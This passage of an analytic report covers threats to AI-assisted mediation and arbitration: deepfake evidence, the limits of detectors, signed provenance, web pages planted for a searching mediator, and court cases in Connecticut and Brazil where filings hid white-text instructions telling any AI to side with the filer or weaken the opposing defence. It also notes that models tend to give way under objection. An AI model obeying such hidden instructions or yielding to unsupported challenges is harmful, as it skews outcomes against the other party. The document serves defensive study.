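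### False witnesses and cloned voices

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing case in a California state court, shows how a judge uncovered fabricated evidence. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer according to Legal Futures, asked in March 2025 for judgment without a trial. Their exhibits included two videos of a woman giving testimony. Michael Berman, writing for the e-discovery organization EDRM, quotes at length from the judge's reasons for finding them fake:

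- The woman's face showed little expression, the video looped, and her mouth didn't match her words.
- Another exhibit appeared to be a real recording of the same witness, and her accent, gestures and choice of words were very different.
- The files' metadata, the information that a device stores with a recording, contained entries that don't usually appear there, such as a copyright claim.
- At a hearing, one plaintiff mentioned that some of the witnesses shown in the exhibits were dead or that she couldn't reach them.

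The judge also found that someone had pasted a color image of a man into a black-and-white doorbell-camera picture, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025).

The plaintiff accepted that the videos used AI but blamed the witness for supplying them. The judge rejected this partly because the metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old to run Apple's AI features. This argument is weak because other companies also make video software and the judge already distrusted the metadata. The comparison with the real recording was much stronger evidence.

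In September 2025 the judge dismissed the case permanently but declined to refer the plaintiffs for prosecution. She refused to reconsider in November, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. She still suspected several other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and technical skill to examine them. A mediator charging a small fee for a $9,400 dispute would have even less to spend, and would usually have no real recording of the witness for comparison.

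A memorandum in the U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant gave federal prosecutors false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later dropped the case without explaining why. The details came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

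A party can also fake a voice recording. Software can imitate a person's voice from a short sample, and the roofer may have several of the homeowner's voicemails. The roofer could use them to make a recording in which the homeowner says "leave it until spring". The homeowner could deny saying it, but the mediator would be weighing a denial against what sounds like proof. Edited recordings are an older problem. *Arbitration and AI* (Walker and Salter, 2025) cites a 2020 newspaper report about doctored audio used against a father in a custody dispute.

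### How often courts encounter fakes

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, asked federal judges whether any litigant had challenged a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. Only 15 of the 929 who answered had seen such a challenge, and 10 of those 15 had seen just one in the previous two years. Most of the challenges arose in civil cases.

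The survey measured accusations, so it could overstate or understate the number of fakes. One of the four cases the researchers could trace concerned a zoomed-in clip of real footage. But a fake that fooled everyone would not be counted, and fewer than half of the judges responded. Federal litigants also usually have lawyers with careers to protect and opponents who examine the exhibits. Parties to a dispute over a holiday rental or a leaking roof are unlikely to have either, so the low figure may not apply to mediation.

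Canadian litigators quoted in Mach's *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (2026) expect more fake evidence and more claims that real evidence is fake. OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could challenge US courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

### How well people and software detect them

People are poor at telling real material from fake. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 studies and found that participants were right about 56% of the time. For images the figure was 53%, close to chance. The fakes in those studies are now old, and newer ones are probably harder to spot.

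Specialized detectors look for faint statistical traces that editing or generating software leaves in a file. They can do very well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on and much worse on others. On *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a benchmark made from material that circulated online in 2024, open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they did on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

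Official guidance is cautious for the same reason. In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, issued guidelines on AI and digital evidence (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). According to the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the guidelines treat commercial detectors as useful for screening but not reliable enough to determine whether evidence is real, especially high-quality video. They also warn judges not to judge authenticity by sight, because the flaws that reveal today's fakes may disappear. Walker and Salter likewise think detection tools are of limited use to arbitrators.

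The general-purpose model inside a mediator isn't a forensic tool, and it often receives a shrunken or compressed copy of a picture, which may have lost the traces that a detector needs. It is better suited to comparisons like the Airbnb guest's, such as checking whether a crack is in the same place in both photographs. An operator would have to test the model on the kind of pictures its own users send, because a model that is accurate on videos of politicians may not be accurate on photographs of chimneys.

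### What a warning from a detector is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose parties submit 10,000 images, of which 2% are fabricated, and the detector catches 90% of fakes but also flags 5% of genuine images. It will flag 180 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 genuine images. Only 180 of the 670 flagged images, about 27%, are fabricated. In general:

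*share of flagged images that are fake = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)*

Here *b* is the share of all images that are fabricated, *t* is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of genuine images that it wrongly flags. The same detector gives very different results as *b* changes:

| Fabricated images | Fakes flagged per 10,000 images | Genuine images flagged | Share of flagged images that are fake |
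|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

If 2% of submitted images were fake, a mediator that ignored every flagged image would therefore discard nearly three genuine pictures for each fake. If false alarms occur at random, a homeowner who submits ten genuine photographs has a 40% chance of having at least one flagged.

A second check makes the warning much more useful. Suppose the mediator asks everyone with a flagged image for the original file, and 80% of honest parties but only 10% of forgers can produce a convincing one. Of the 260 images without a convincing original, 162 are fake, or 62%. Of the 410 with one, only 18 are fake, or about 4%. The mediator still can't be sure about any single image, but it has a fair idea of which ones to investigate further.

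The 90% detection rate also depends on forgers not preparing for the detector. If the roofer can use the same detector, they can keep altering a photograph until it passes, much as a party tunes a statement on a surrogate model. Passing would then be very weak evidence that the photograph is genuine.

### Signed records, original files and outside checks

A mediator can ask for evidence of where a file came from instead of looking for signs of forgery. Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed provenance record. When someone takes a picture, the camera computes a short code from the image data and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one pixel changes the code, so the signature no longer matches. Editing software can add its own signed entries, which gives the mediator a history of the file.

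A valid signature shows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the scene was real. The roofer could use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a good screen, or to photograph somebody else's roof. The signing system can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image that a different camera had taken. A missing signature proves little, since many devices don't create one and many websites and messaging services remove it.

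Original files have a similar limit. According to Lee's account of the Canadian guidelines, logs and metadata can help show that a file hasn't changed since someone saved it, but not that its content was real. A party can also edit metadata, as the California judge suspected. Honest people often have no original because they replaced a phone or kept only the copy they sent in a message. The guidelines encourage parties to preserve files in their original format when a dispute over authenticity is likely, but a homeowner photographing a wet ceiling may not expect a dispute.

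With live capture, the mediator's app opens the party's camera and gives an instruction the party couldn't have predicted, such as placing a tape measure against the left side of the flashing. This makes it harder to use a prepared picture, but software can feed a false video into the app in place of the camera's feed, and a party can stage real damage before filming it. Live capture also can't show what the mortar looked like in spring if someone has since repaired it. And the roofer needs the homeowner's permission to climb onto the roof again.

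The most useful checks rely on records that the party doesn't control. If the roofer claims to have bought flashing in March, the mediator can ask for the bank transaction and the supplier's delivery record. These have to come directly from the bank and the supplier, since a party can forge a bank statement as easily as an invoice. Even then, a $400 payment doesn't show what was bought, and a friendly supplier could confirm a false sale. Small jobs often involve cash, and a party may reasonably object to showing a mediator their bank records over a minor point.

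The Canadian guidelines also suggest asking who says that a picture shows what happened, which requires no technology. They advise judges to notice careful phrases like "I received this video from another person", which show only that someone has the file. A mediator can ask the roofer who took each photograph, when, and from where. The roofer may lie, but the homeowner then has a specific claim to dispute.

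### Web pages planted for the mediator

If a mediator can search the web, a party can also publish a page for it to find. The roofer might post an article on a site that looks like a trade association's, stating that short flashing is standard on old chimneys. Because the model finds the article itself rather than receiving it from the roofer, the article looks like independent research, and the homeowner has no reason to suspect that the roofer wrote it.

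Models can rely heavily on web searches when settling disputes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) examines disputes on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. When bettors disagree about what happened, holders of a digital token vote on the answer. The researchers asked five models to search the web and decide 259 such disputes. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final result in 89.6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0% and GPT-4o in 78.4%.

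Those figures may be somewhat high. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the vote, but a search could still have returned later pages that showed the result. The token holders' answer also isn't always right. In one case, bettors traded more than $200 million on whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit, and many disputed the ruling that he hadn't.

Wen and colleagues did not plant any false pages, so the study doesn't show how easily such pages would have changed the models' answers. It does suggest that consistent answers are poor protection against them. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of the disputes, but a model that finds the same false page three times will also be consistent. News outlets covered many of the Polymarket events, so the models had other sources to compare, but a question about a particular roofing product might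 lead to only two or three pages, and the roofer could have written one of them.

The simplest defense is to forbid searching, as the American Arbitration Association does for its AI arbitrator, but this also prevents the mediator from looking up the manufacturer's real specifications. A compromise is to let it search a fixed list of sources, such as building codes and manufacturers' sites, and to show both parties every page it relied on. The operator could also exclude pages that appeared after the dispute began. That wouldn't stop a company with many disputes, which could publish an article supporting its position years in advance.

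### Where the US evidence rules stand

The committee that drafts the Federal Rules of Evidence has worked on two AI proposals. Neither has taken effect, and neither would bind a private mediator, but an operator could borrow from them.

Proposed Rule 707 covers material that a party openly presents as the product of AI. Suppose the roofer used a program to estimate from photographs how long the mortar had been decaying. If a human expert gave that opinion, a federal court would require proof that the expert's methods were reliable. The rule would apply the same standard to the program, so that nobody could avoid it by leaving the expert out. The latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the program works.

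The second proposal, Rule 901(c), concerns suspected fakes. At present a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that an item is genuine. The draft, printed by the committee's chair, Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, has two steps:

1. The party who calls an item an AI fake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree.
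2. If that party does so, the other side must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

Public comments on Rule 707 were mixed. The Justice Department argued that courts already handle machine output well, while groups including the American Civil Liberties Union said the rule was needed now, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee decided to study both proposals further. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it also favored further study of Rule 707 in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was then at least three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether either rule is necessary. Law360 reported that by November officials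 were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The committee held off on a rule for deepfakes because courts have seen so few, but it wants a finished draft ready in case that changes. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that 55% of judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge favored amending the rules, compared with 5 of the 15 who had faced one.

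### Dismissing genuine evidence as fake

The first step in the draft rule exists because parties can also exploit suspicion of fakes. Once everyone knows that photographs can be faked, a party can dismiss a genuine one as AI-generated, an advantage lawyers call the liar's dividend. If the homeowner submits a real photograph of flashing that is too short, the roofer can simply say that anyone could have made it. A mediator that gave less weight to every challenged picture would encourage both parties to challenge everything.

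In the survey, 82% of judges who had never seen a deepfake challenge said they would want some initial showing before looking into one. Furman's report cites a 2019 federal appeals decision that upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In the Ontario case *R. v. Medow* (2025), the court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that police camera footage was manipulated. Under the Canadian guidelines, a challenge should rest on something specific, such as an unexplained edit, a missing original or a reason to lie.

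An AI mediator may be less able to maintain this position. Models tend to give way when a user objects, and if a roofer calls the photograph a fake in a private chat, the homeowner can't reply immediately. Detectors also make it easy to produce an objection that looks specific. Suppose the roofer runs the homeowner's ten genuine photographs through five detectors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. The roofer can then submit that result and leave out the other 49. A mediator should therefore choose the detector itself, or require a party to report every test it ran.

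A strict first step can disadvantage a homeowner facing a well-made forgery, who may have nothing to point to except their own knowledge that it's false. The mediator can reduce this problem by asking both sides for originals at the start, before anyone has made an accusation. It can also avoid ruling on the picture. The flashing is still on the roof, so the mediator could propose that the parties split the cost of a neutral inspector and agree in advance what the homeowner will pay if the metal is long enough and what they will pay if it isn't.

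## Professional rules, sanctions and human review

In 2026, judges in the United States and Brazil punished people for hiding instructions to AI in court filings, under duties that long predate AI. Those duties barely restrict a party from wording a truthful statement to sway an AI model. They are also weaker in mediation, where nobody can fine a party. Better detection would probably deter more manipulation than bigger fines would. Human reviewers would be more useful if they read the file before they read the AI's draft.

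### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In October 2025 Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut state court, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. According to Ward (2026), in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*, he asked on July 24, 2026 for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the other side fails to respond properly. The motion contained tiny white text telling any AI that read it to agree with the filing and to reverse the clerk's earlier denial.

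Accounts differ on who found the text. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, credits someone working for the court. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, say that Judge Walter Spader noticed it while reviewing the docket on paper. The court's order says only that "the Court" found it, after two of Elliott's filings seemed to have more white space than his others. Either way, a person became suspicious, not detection software.

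Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him against concealing text. On the morning of the hearing, Elliott filed another document with concealed text, this time a greeting and a link to a YouTube video. He told the judge that the original instructions were a citizen's audit. Some earlier orders had consisted of the single word "DENIED", so he wanted to know whether anyone was really reading his filings. He said that he had copied part of the instructions into a second filing by mistake, and that the later messages were a joke.

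The judge didn't believe him. In the ruling, quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), Spader reasoned that Elliott could have addressed any AI in plain, visible words, so hiding the instruction was itself evidence of a bad purpose. Elliott later told Koebler that the audit could have had only two outcomes. Either the court had no AI and nobody would have found the instruction, or it had one and the audit would have revealed the AI. But an AI could also have followed the instruction without anyone noticing, and Elliott would have benefited. He could have run an honest test without asking for a favorable result, and so could the researchers who called their hidden prompts traps for careless reviewers.

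Spader compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, a private approach to a judge that the other side can't hear or answer. He also compared it to having an automated agent secretly contact a juror during a trial. His court didn't use AI to review filings, so the text affected no ruling, but he held that the attempt was wrong in itself. He didn't object to honest use of AI, and had used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian decision he cited.

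On August 6 Spader took away Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott can continue the lawsuit but has to file on paper at the clerk's office. Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably solve the problem. An operator could similarly accept only page images from a party caught hiding text. The sanction is a mild deterrent, though, because Elliott has to make some trips to the courthouse but pays no fine.

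### The Brazilian labor case

The decision that Spader had translated came from a labor court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, on May 12, 2026. A worker had claimed R$842,500.87 for unpaid wages, overtime and hazardous work. White text in the petition instructed any AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents. Because defendants contest petitions, the most likely target was an AI used by the employer's lawyers. The employer never responded, and the court granted part of the claim.

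The regional labor court that developed Galileu, an AI tool used by Brazil's labor courts, says that Galileu detected the hidden text, kept it from being processed and alerted the user, and that the judge then examined the text before deciding what to do (statement reproduced in AI Incident Database, *Report 7314*, 2026). Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, says the court itself exposed the text by changing the font color. Both accounts can be true if the software flagged the text and the judge confirmed it, though the court that built Galileu has an interest in advertising its success.

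The judge held the worker's two lawyers jointly liable for a fine of 10% of the claim, about R$84,250, or roughly $16,000 according to Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*. The law allowed up to 20%. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of another state's bar, explains that the judge weighed the seriousness of the conduct and the need for deterrence against the lack of actual harm.

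Brazilian law normally leaves it to the bar to punish lawyers, which gave the lawyers a possible defense. The judge held that this rule protects the work of representing a client, and that sabotaging the courts is not part of that work. He spared the worker, who hadn't written the petition and lacked the technical knowledge to do so. He also ruled that the offense was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not any AI followed it. He reported the lawyers to the bar.

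The lawyers publicly rejected the fine and said they had meant to protect their client from AI (Tavares, 2026, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*). Their explanation is hard to accept, because the instruction could help the client only by weakening the employer's defense. Published accounts of the case do not report a decision on appeal.

### Who catches hidden text

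Other Brazilian courts soon found more cases. The table sets three of them beside the two above.

| Case | Who noticed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | The judge or court staff | Loss of electronic filing |
| Parauapebas, Pará | Galileu, then the judge | R$84,250 |
| Ibirité, Minas Gerais | The opposing law firm | About R$8,100 |
| Campinas, São Paulo | The court, using AI tools | Ten times the monthly minimum wage, about R$16,200 |
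| Supreme Court, September 2026 | The court's technology office | R$3,242, in the first two votes |

In the São Paulo case, a lawyer filed a petition against a bank in 2025, but the court didn't find the hidden text until May 2026. Macia (2026) reports the fine in *CNJ aprova orientações para combater comandos ocultos à IA em petições*, and adds that the court had searched for such text and found the same command in several cases.

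The Supreme Court case is the most relevant to hidden text that doesn't look like a command. A lawyer hid more than 400 words of favorable argument, and the result he wanted, in two places in a filing. He admitted it, took sole responsibility and said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had ignored his point. Justice Zanin, who said he doesn't use AI to analyze cases, reported him to the bar and to federal prosecutors. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) describes the first two votes for a fine. A filter that looks only for commands could miss text like this, but a rule against concealment covers it.

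In October Justice Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000, according to *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026). By November the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional matters, had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings (Bonin, 2026, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*). The practice is therefore not confined to a few isolated cases, but the court's detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many such filings it missed.

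Sagin points out that a national database held 3.6 billion Brazilian court documents as plain text by 2023, so a later search can expose a lawyer whose misconduct went unnoticed at first. An operator that deletes mediation files soon after a settlement loses the chance to find misconduct this way.

### Which duties reach which tactics

Connecticut's newest rules on AI did not cover Elliott's conduct. Since June 2026 they have required anyone who signs a filing to verify the citations and evidence that an AI produced. Spader wrote that this duty deals with unreliable AI output, while Elliott had tampered with the AI's input. Spader relied instead on good faith, candor and a court's inherent authority over its proceedings.

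The table shows how far the main duties extend. Some of the entries are inferences, because courts have decided so few cases.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Hidden instructions | Truthful but tuned drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candor to the court | Lawyers, and in Connecticut anyone before the court | Yes | No |
| Fairness to the opponent | Lawyers | Probably | No |
| Certifying a filing in good faith | Anyone who signs it | Yes | No |
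| Connecticut's duty to verify AI output | Anyone who signs a filing | No | No |
| Honesty under the AAA's AI-led rules | Parties and their representatives | Yes | No |
| Ciarb's guideline on AI | Those who adopt it | Probably | Perhaps, through disclosure |

Bush and Gray note that rules written for lawyers don't bind people who represent themselves. The duty to certify, however, applies to them too. In US federal courts, it comes from Rule 11 of the procedural rules, which judges invoke against both lawyers and unrepresented parties, according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. But the rule only requires that a filing have a proper purpose and enough support in fact and law, so if the roofer's two-hundredth draft is accurate, the 199 earlier drafts don't matter under the rule.

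The American Arbitration Association requires honesty from everyone in its AI-led cases. If a party breaks the standards of conduct, the association may stop administering the case, or that party's related cases as well. This could hurt a company with fifty pending claims, but it may not deter a homeowner who owes money and would be glad to see the case stop before an award.

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) published a guideline in March 2025 that parties can choose to adopt. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Setting Standards* (2025) explains that arbitrators may require a party to disclose its use of AI if that use could affect the evidence or the outcome. If the party doesn't comply, the arbitrators can take this into account when deciding who pays the costs. But they may not regulate a party's private use of AI if local courts generally allow such use and it doesn't interfere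 with the proceedings or damage their integrity.

Tuned drafting could fall on either side of this line. Writing a statement at home with a chatbot looks like private use, but a party that tests two hundred versions against a model of the arbitrator is trying to affect the outcome, so an arbitrator could arguably order disclosure. No other duty in the table comes as close to covering tuned drafting. Even under such an order, the party would only have to admit to the tuning, and the arbitrator would have to decide how much to discount a statement that may be entirely true.

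### Why mediation is harder

Some deception is normal in mediation. The roofer might say that they will never take less than $8,000 when they would settle for $4,000. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most US states base their rules for lawyers, apply the strict duty of candor only before a tribunal, which includes courts and binding arbitration but not mediation. A lawyer in mediation still may not make a false statement of material fact. But according to the official comment to that rule, people don't ordinarily take claims about price, or about what a party would accept, as statements of fact.

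The roofer's lawyer may therefore bluff about the roofer's lowest price but may not invent an inspection. Hidden instructions to the mediator aren't bluffing, because the homeowner can't discount them. The Model Rules also forbid dishonesty and deceit generally, which should cover a lawyer who plants such instructions. If the roofer has no lawyer, only ordinary fraud law and the operator's terms of use apply.

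Spader's comparison with a secret approach to a judge also works less well here, because private conversations with the mediator are a normal part of mediation. Hidden text is wrong in a private session because the operator and any human mediator can't see it either. The operator's terms should therefore ban text concealed from any human reader, not only text concealed from the other party.

Confidentiality makes misconduct harder to punish. Under the Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that about a dozen US states have adopted, a mediator generally may not report on a mediation to a court that could rule on the same dispute. The Act has exceptions, including one for complaints of professional misconduct, but they are of little use against a roofer who has no professional license. The Act also defines a mediator as an individual, so it is unclear whether it covers a session run by an AI.

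A mediator can't fine anyone or order a party to pay costs. It can end the session, but if it keeps the reason confidential, the homeowner learns only that the mediation failed. The homeowner may then negotiate directly with the same roofer the next day, unaware of the hidden text.

An operator can fix part of this by contract. Before the mediation starts, both parties could agree that:

- the operator may tell the other side about concealed text or a proven forgery;
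- the offending party pays the whole fee;
- the other party can cancel the settlement if either comes to light within a year.

The list of grounds for cancelling a settlement should stay short and concrete. If a party could cancel because the other side's account was "misleading", many people who regretted a deal would try. Even when a document contains hidden text, the party who submitted it should have a chance to explain, since the text may be harmless.

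### When a fine deters

Suppose a hidden instruction raises a party's chance of winning a claim by 5 percentage points. On average it is worth 5% of the claim. If the fine is 10% of the claim, as in Parauapebas, a party who cares only about money will be deterred by the fine alone only if the chance of getting caught is more than 50%:

*detection rate needed = gain / fine*

This assumes that a party who gets caught keeps the gain, for instance because the discovery comes after the money has changed hands. If the court or mediator finds the text in time to cancel its effect, cheating pays only when it goes unnoticed, and the required rate falls to a third:

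*detection rate needed = gain / (gain + fine)*

The table applies both formulas to the Brazilian fine and to the legal maximum.

| Gain, as a share of the claim | 10% fine, gain kept | 10% fine, gain lost | 20% fine, gain kept | 20% fine, gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| 15% | Fine too small | 60% | 75% | 43% |

The last row is close to the roofing example, in which manipulation raises a proposal on a $9,400 bill by $1,400. A 10% fine would be $940, so a roofer who kept the extra $1,400 would come out ahead even if caught every time. Undoing the settlement therefore matters more than the fine.

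Whether a fine deters also depends on who pays it. Suppose the two lawyers in Parauapebas would have received 30% of whatever the worker won. A 5-point increase in the chance of winning would have been worth 1.5% of the claim to them, so a fine of 10% of the claim would deter them if the detection rate were above 15%, even if they kept the gain when caught. A roofer without a lawyer keeps the whole gain, so deterring one takes a larger fine or a higher detection rate. A fixed fine deters less as the claim grows. At a 50% detection rate, a fine of R$8,100 deters a 5-point tactic only if the claim is below R$81,000.

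Suspension could cost a lawyer far more than the R$8,100 fine, since it could mean months without work. In June 2026 the bar in the state of Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for using hidden commands (Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026)). The bar in Paraíba suspended two more lawyers in July (PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026)). In a separate Paraíba case, an appeal judge refused to suspend fines totaling R$32,800 (PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026)), so lawyers can't count on quick relief.

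People also don't calculate this neatly. Most parties wouldn't plant hidden text even if they stood to gain, and Elliott kept hiding messages after a judge had warned him. The formulas are more useful for deciding where an operator should spend its money. Scanning files for hidden text is cheap, so it is probably a more practical deterrent than bigger fines. Fines are much less practical against omissions and false priorities. If a mediator could prove only 2% of them, deterring a tactic worth 5% of the claim would take a fine of two and a half times the claim, and no sensible system would impose that on a homeowner who may have forgotten a text message.

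### What a human signature adds

Brazil's National Justice Council requires human review whenever courts use AI and forbids decisions made by AI alone. CIJMG (2026), the intelligence center of the Minas Gerais courts, calls a judge's own caution and constant control the most effective barrier to manipulation. This is an official opinion, not a measured result, and the cases above only partly support it. A human reader noticed the white space in Connecticut, but the software flagged the manipulation in Pará, and the opponent's lawyers flagged it in Minas Gerais.

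Someone who reviews an AI's draft is in a worse position than the reader in Connecticut, who had the filing to look at. The reviewer has to go back to the parties' submissions to check for manipulation, and even these will look normal if a party only adjusted the wording to sway the AI.

Most evidence on whether people catch a machine's mistakes comes from fields other than mediation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only about 46% of the time.

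Arbitrators may do better, because a draft award gives reasons that they can check, for example by comparing a quotation with the contract in the file. They may also do worse, because an award of $6,100 on a $9,400 bill could seem reasonable even if the right figure was $4,700, and no later scan or biopsy will reveal the error. If reviewers restored the right figure in a fifth of manipulated cases and approved the rest, the average effect of manipulation would fall only from $1,400 to $1,120.

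The human arbitrator also has little time, because the American Arbitration Association's rules require an award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments on the summaries. The $2,500 filing cost covers both the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. Even if the association kept none of it, an arbitrator who charged $400 an hour would use it up in a little over six hours. That may be enough for a short case file, but it gives the arbitrator little reason to start again from the original documents.

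The law mostly deals with who takes responsibility for a decision rather than whether that person would have spotted a mistake. Ciarb's guideline makes arbitrators responsible for every part of an award, however much AI they used. Charles Russell Speechlys cite the Yukos arbitration litigation, in which assistants' help in drafting the award did not invalidate it because the arbitrators had assumed responsibility for it. This gives an injured party someone to hold accountable, but it doesn't help a party who never learns that the draft was slanted.

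Brazilian judges may decide whether to mention that AI helped write a ruling, although the court's systems must log it, according to a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges described in Queiroz (2026), *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*. Parties may therefore not know that there was an AI draft, and those who don't know have no reason to ask for a fresh look by a human.

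The most promising change is to have the reviewer read the submissions and write down a tentative figure before seeing the AI's. If the reviewer writes $4,700 and the AI proposes $6,100, the reviewer has a reason to find out why the figures differ. The reviewer should work from the original documents rather than the AI's summaries, since Ciarb's guideline warns that an arbitrator who relies on a summary may miss arguments the AI didn't highlight. This loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so an institution might use this check only for disputes over large sums and a random sample of the rest.

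How often reviewers edit drafts is a poor measure of how carefully they check them. An arbitrator who rewrote one draft in ten at random would look careful but leave about nine-tenths of the manipulated drafts unchanged. An institution could test reviewers better by planting known errors in some practice drafts and counting how many each reviewer corrects.

In mediation, the parties decide whether to accept a settlement. Some services may have a human mediator read the file. Otherwise, the only people who check the $6,100 proposal are the roofer, who has no reason to complain, and the homeowner, who hasn't seen the roofer's private statement. The operator could let the homeowner request a human review before accepting, and have the reviewer read both sides' original submissions without first seeing the AI's figure.
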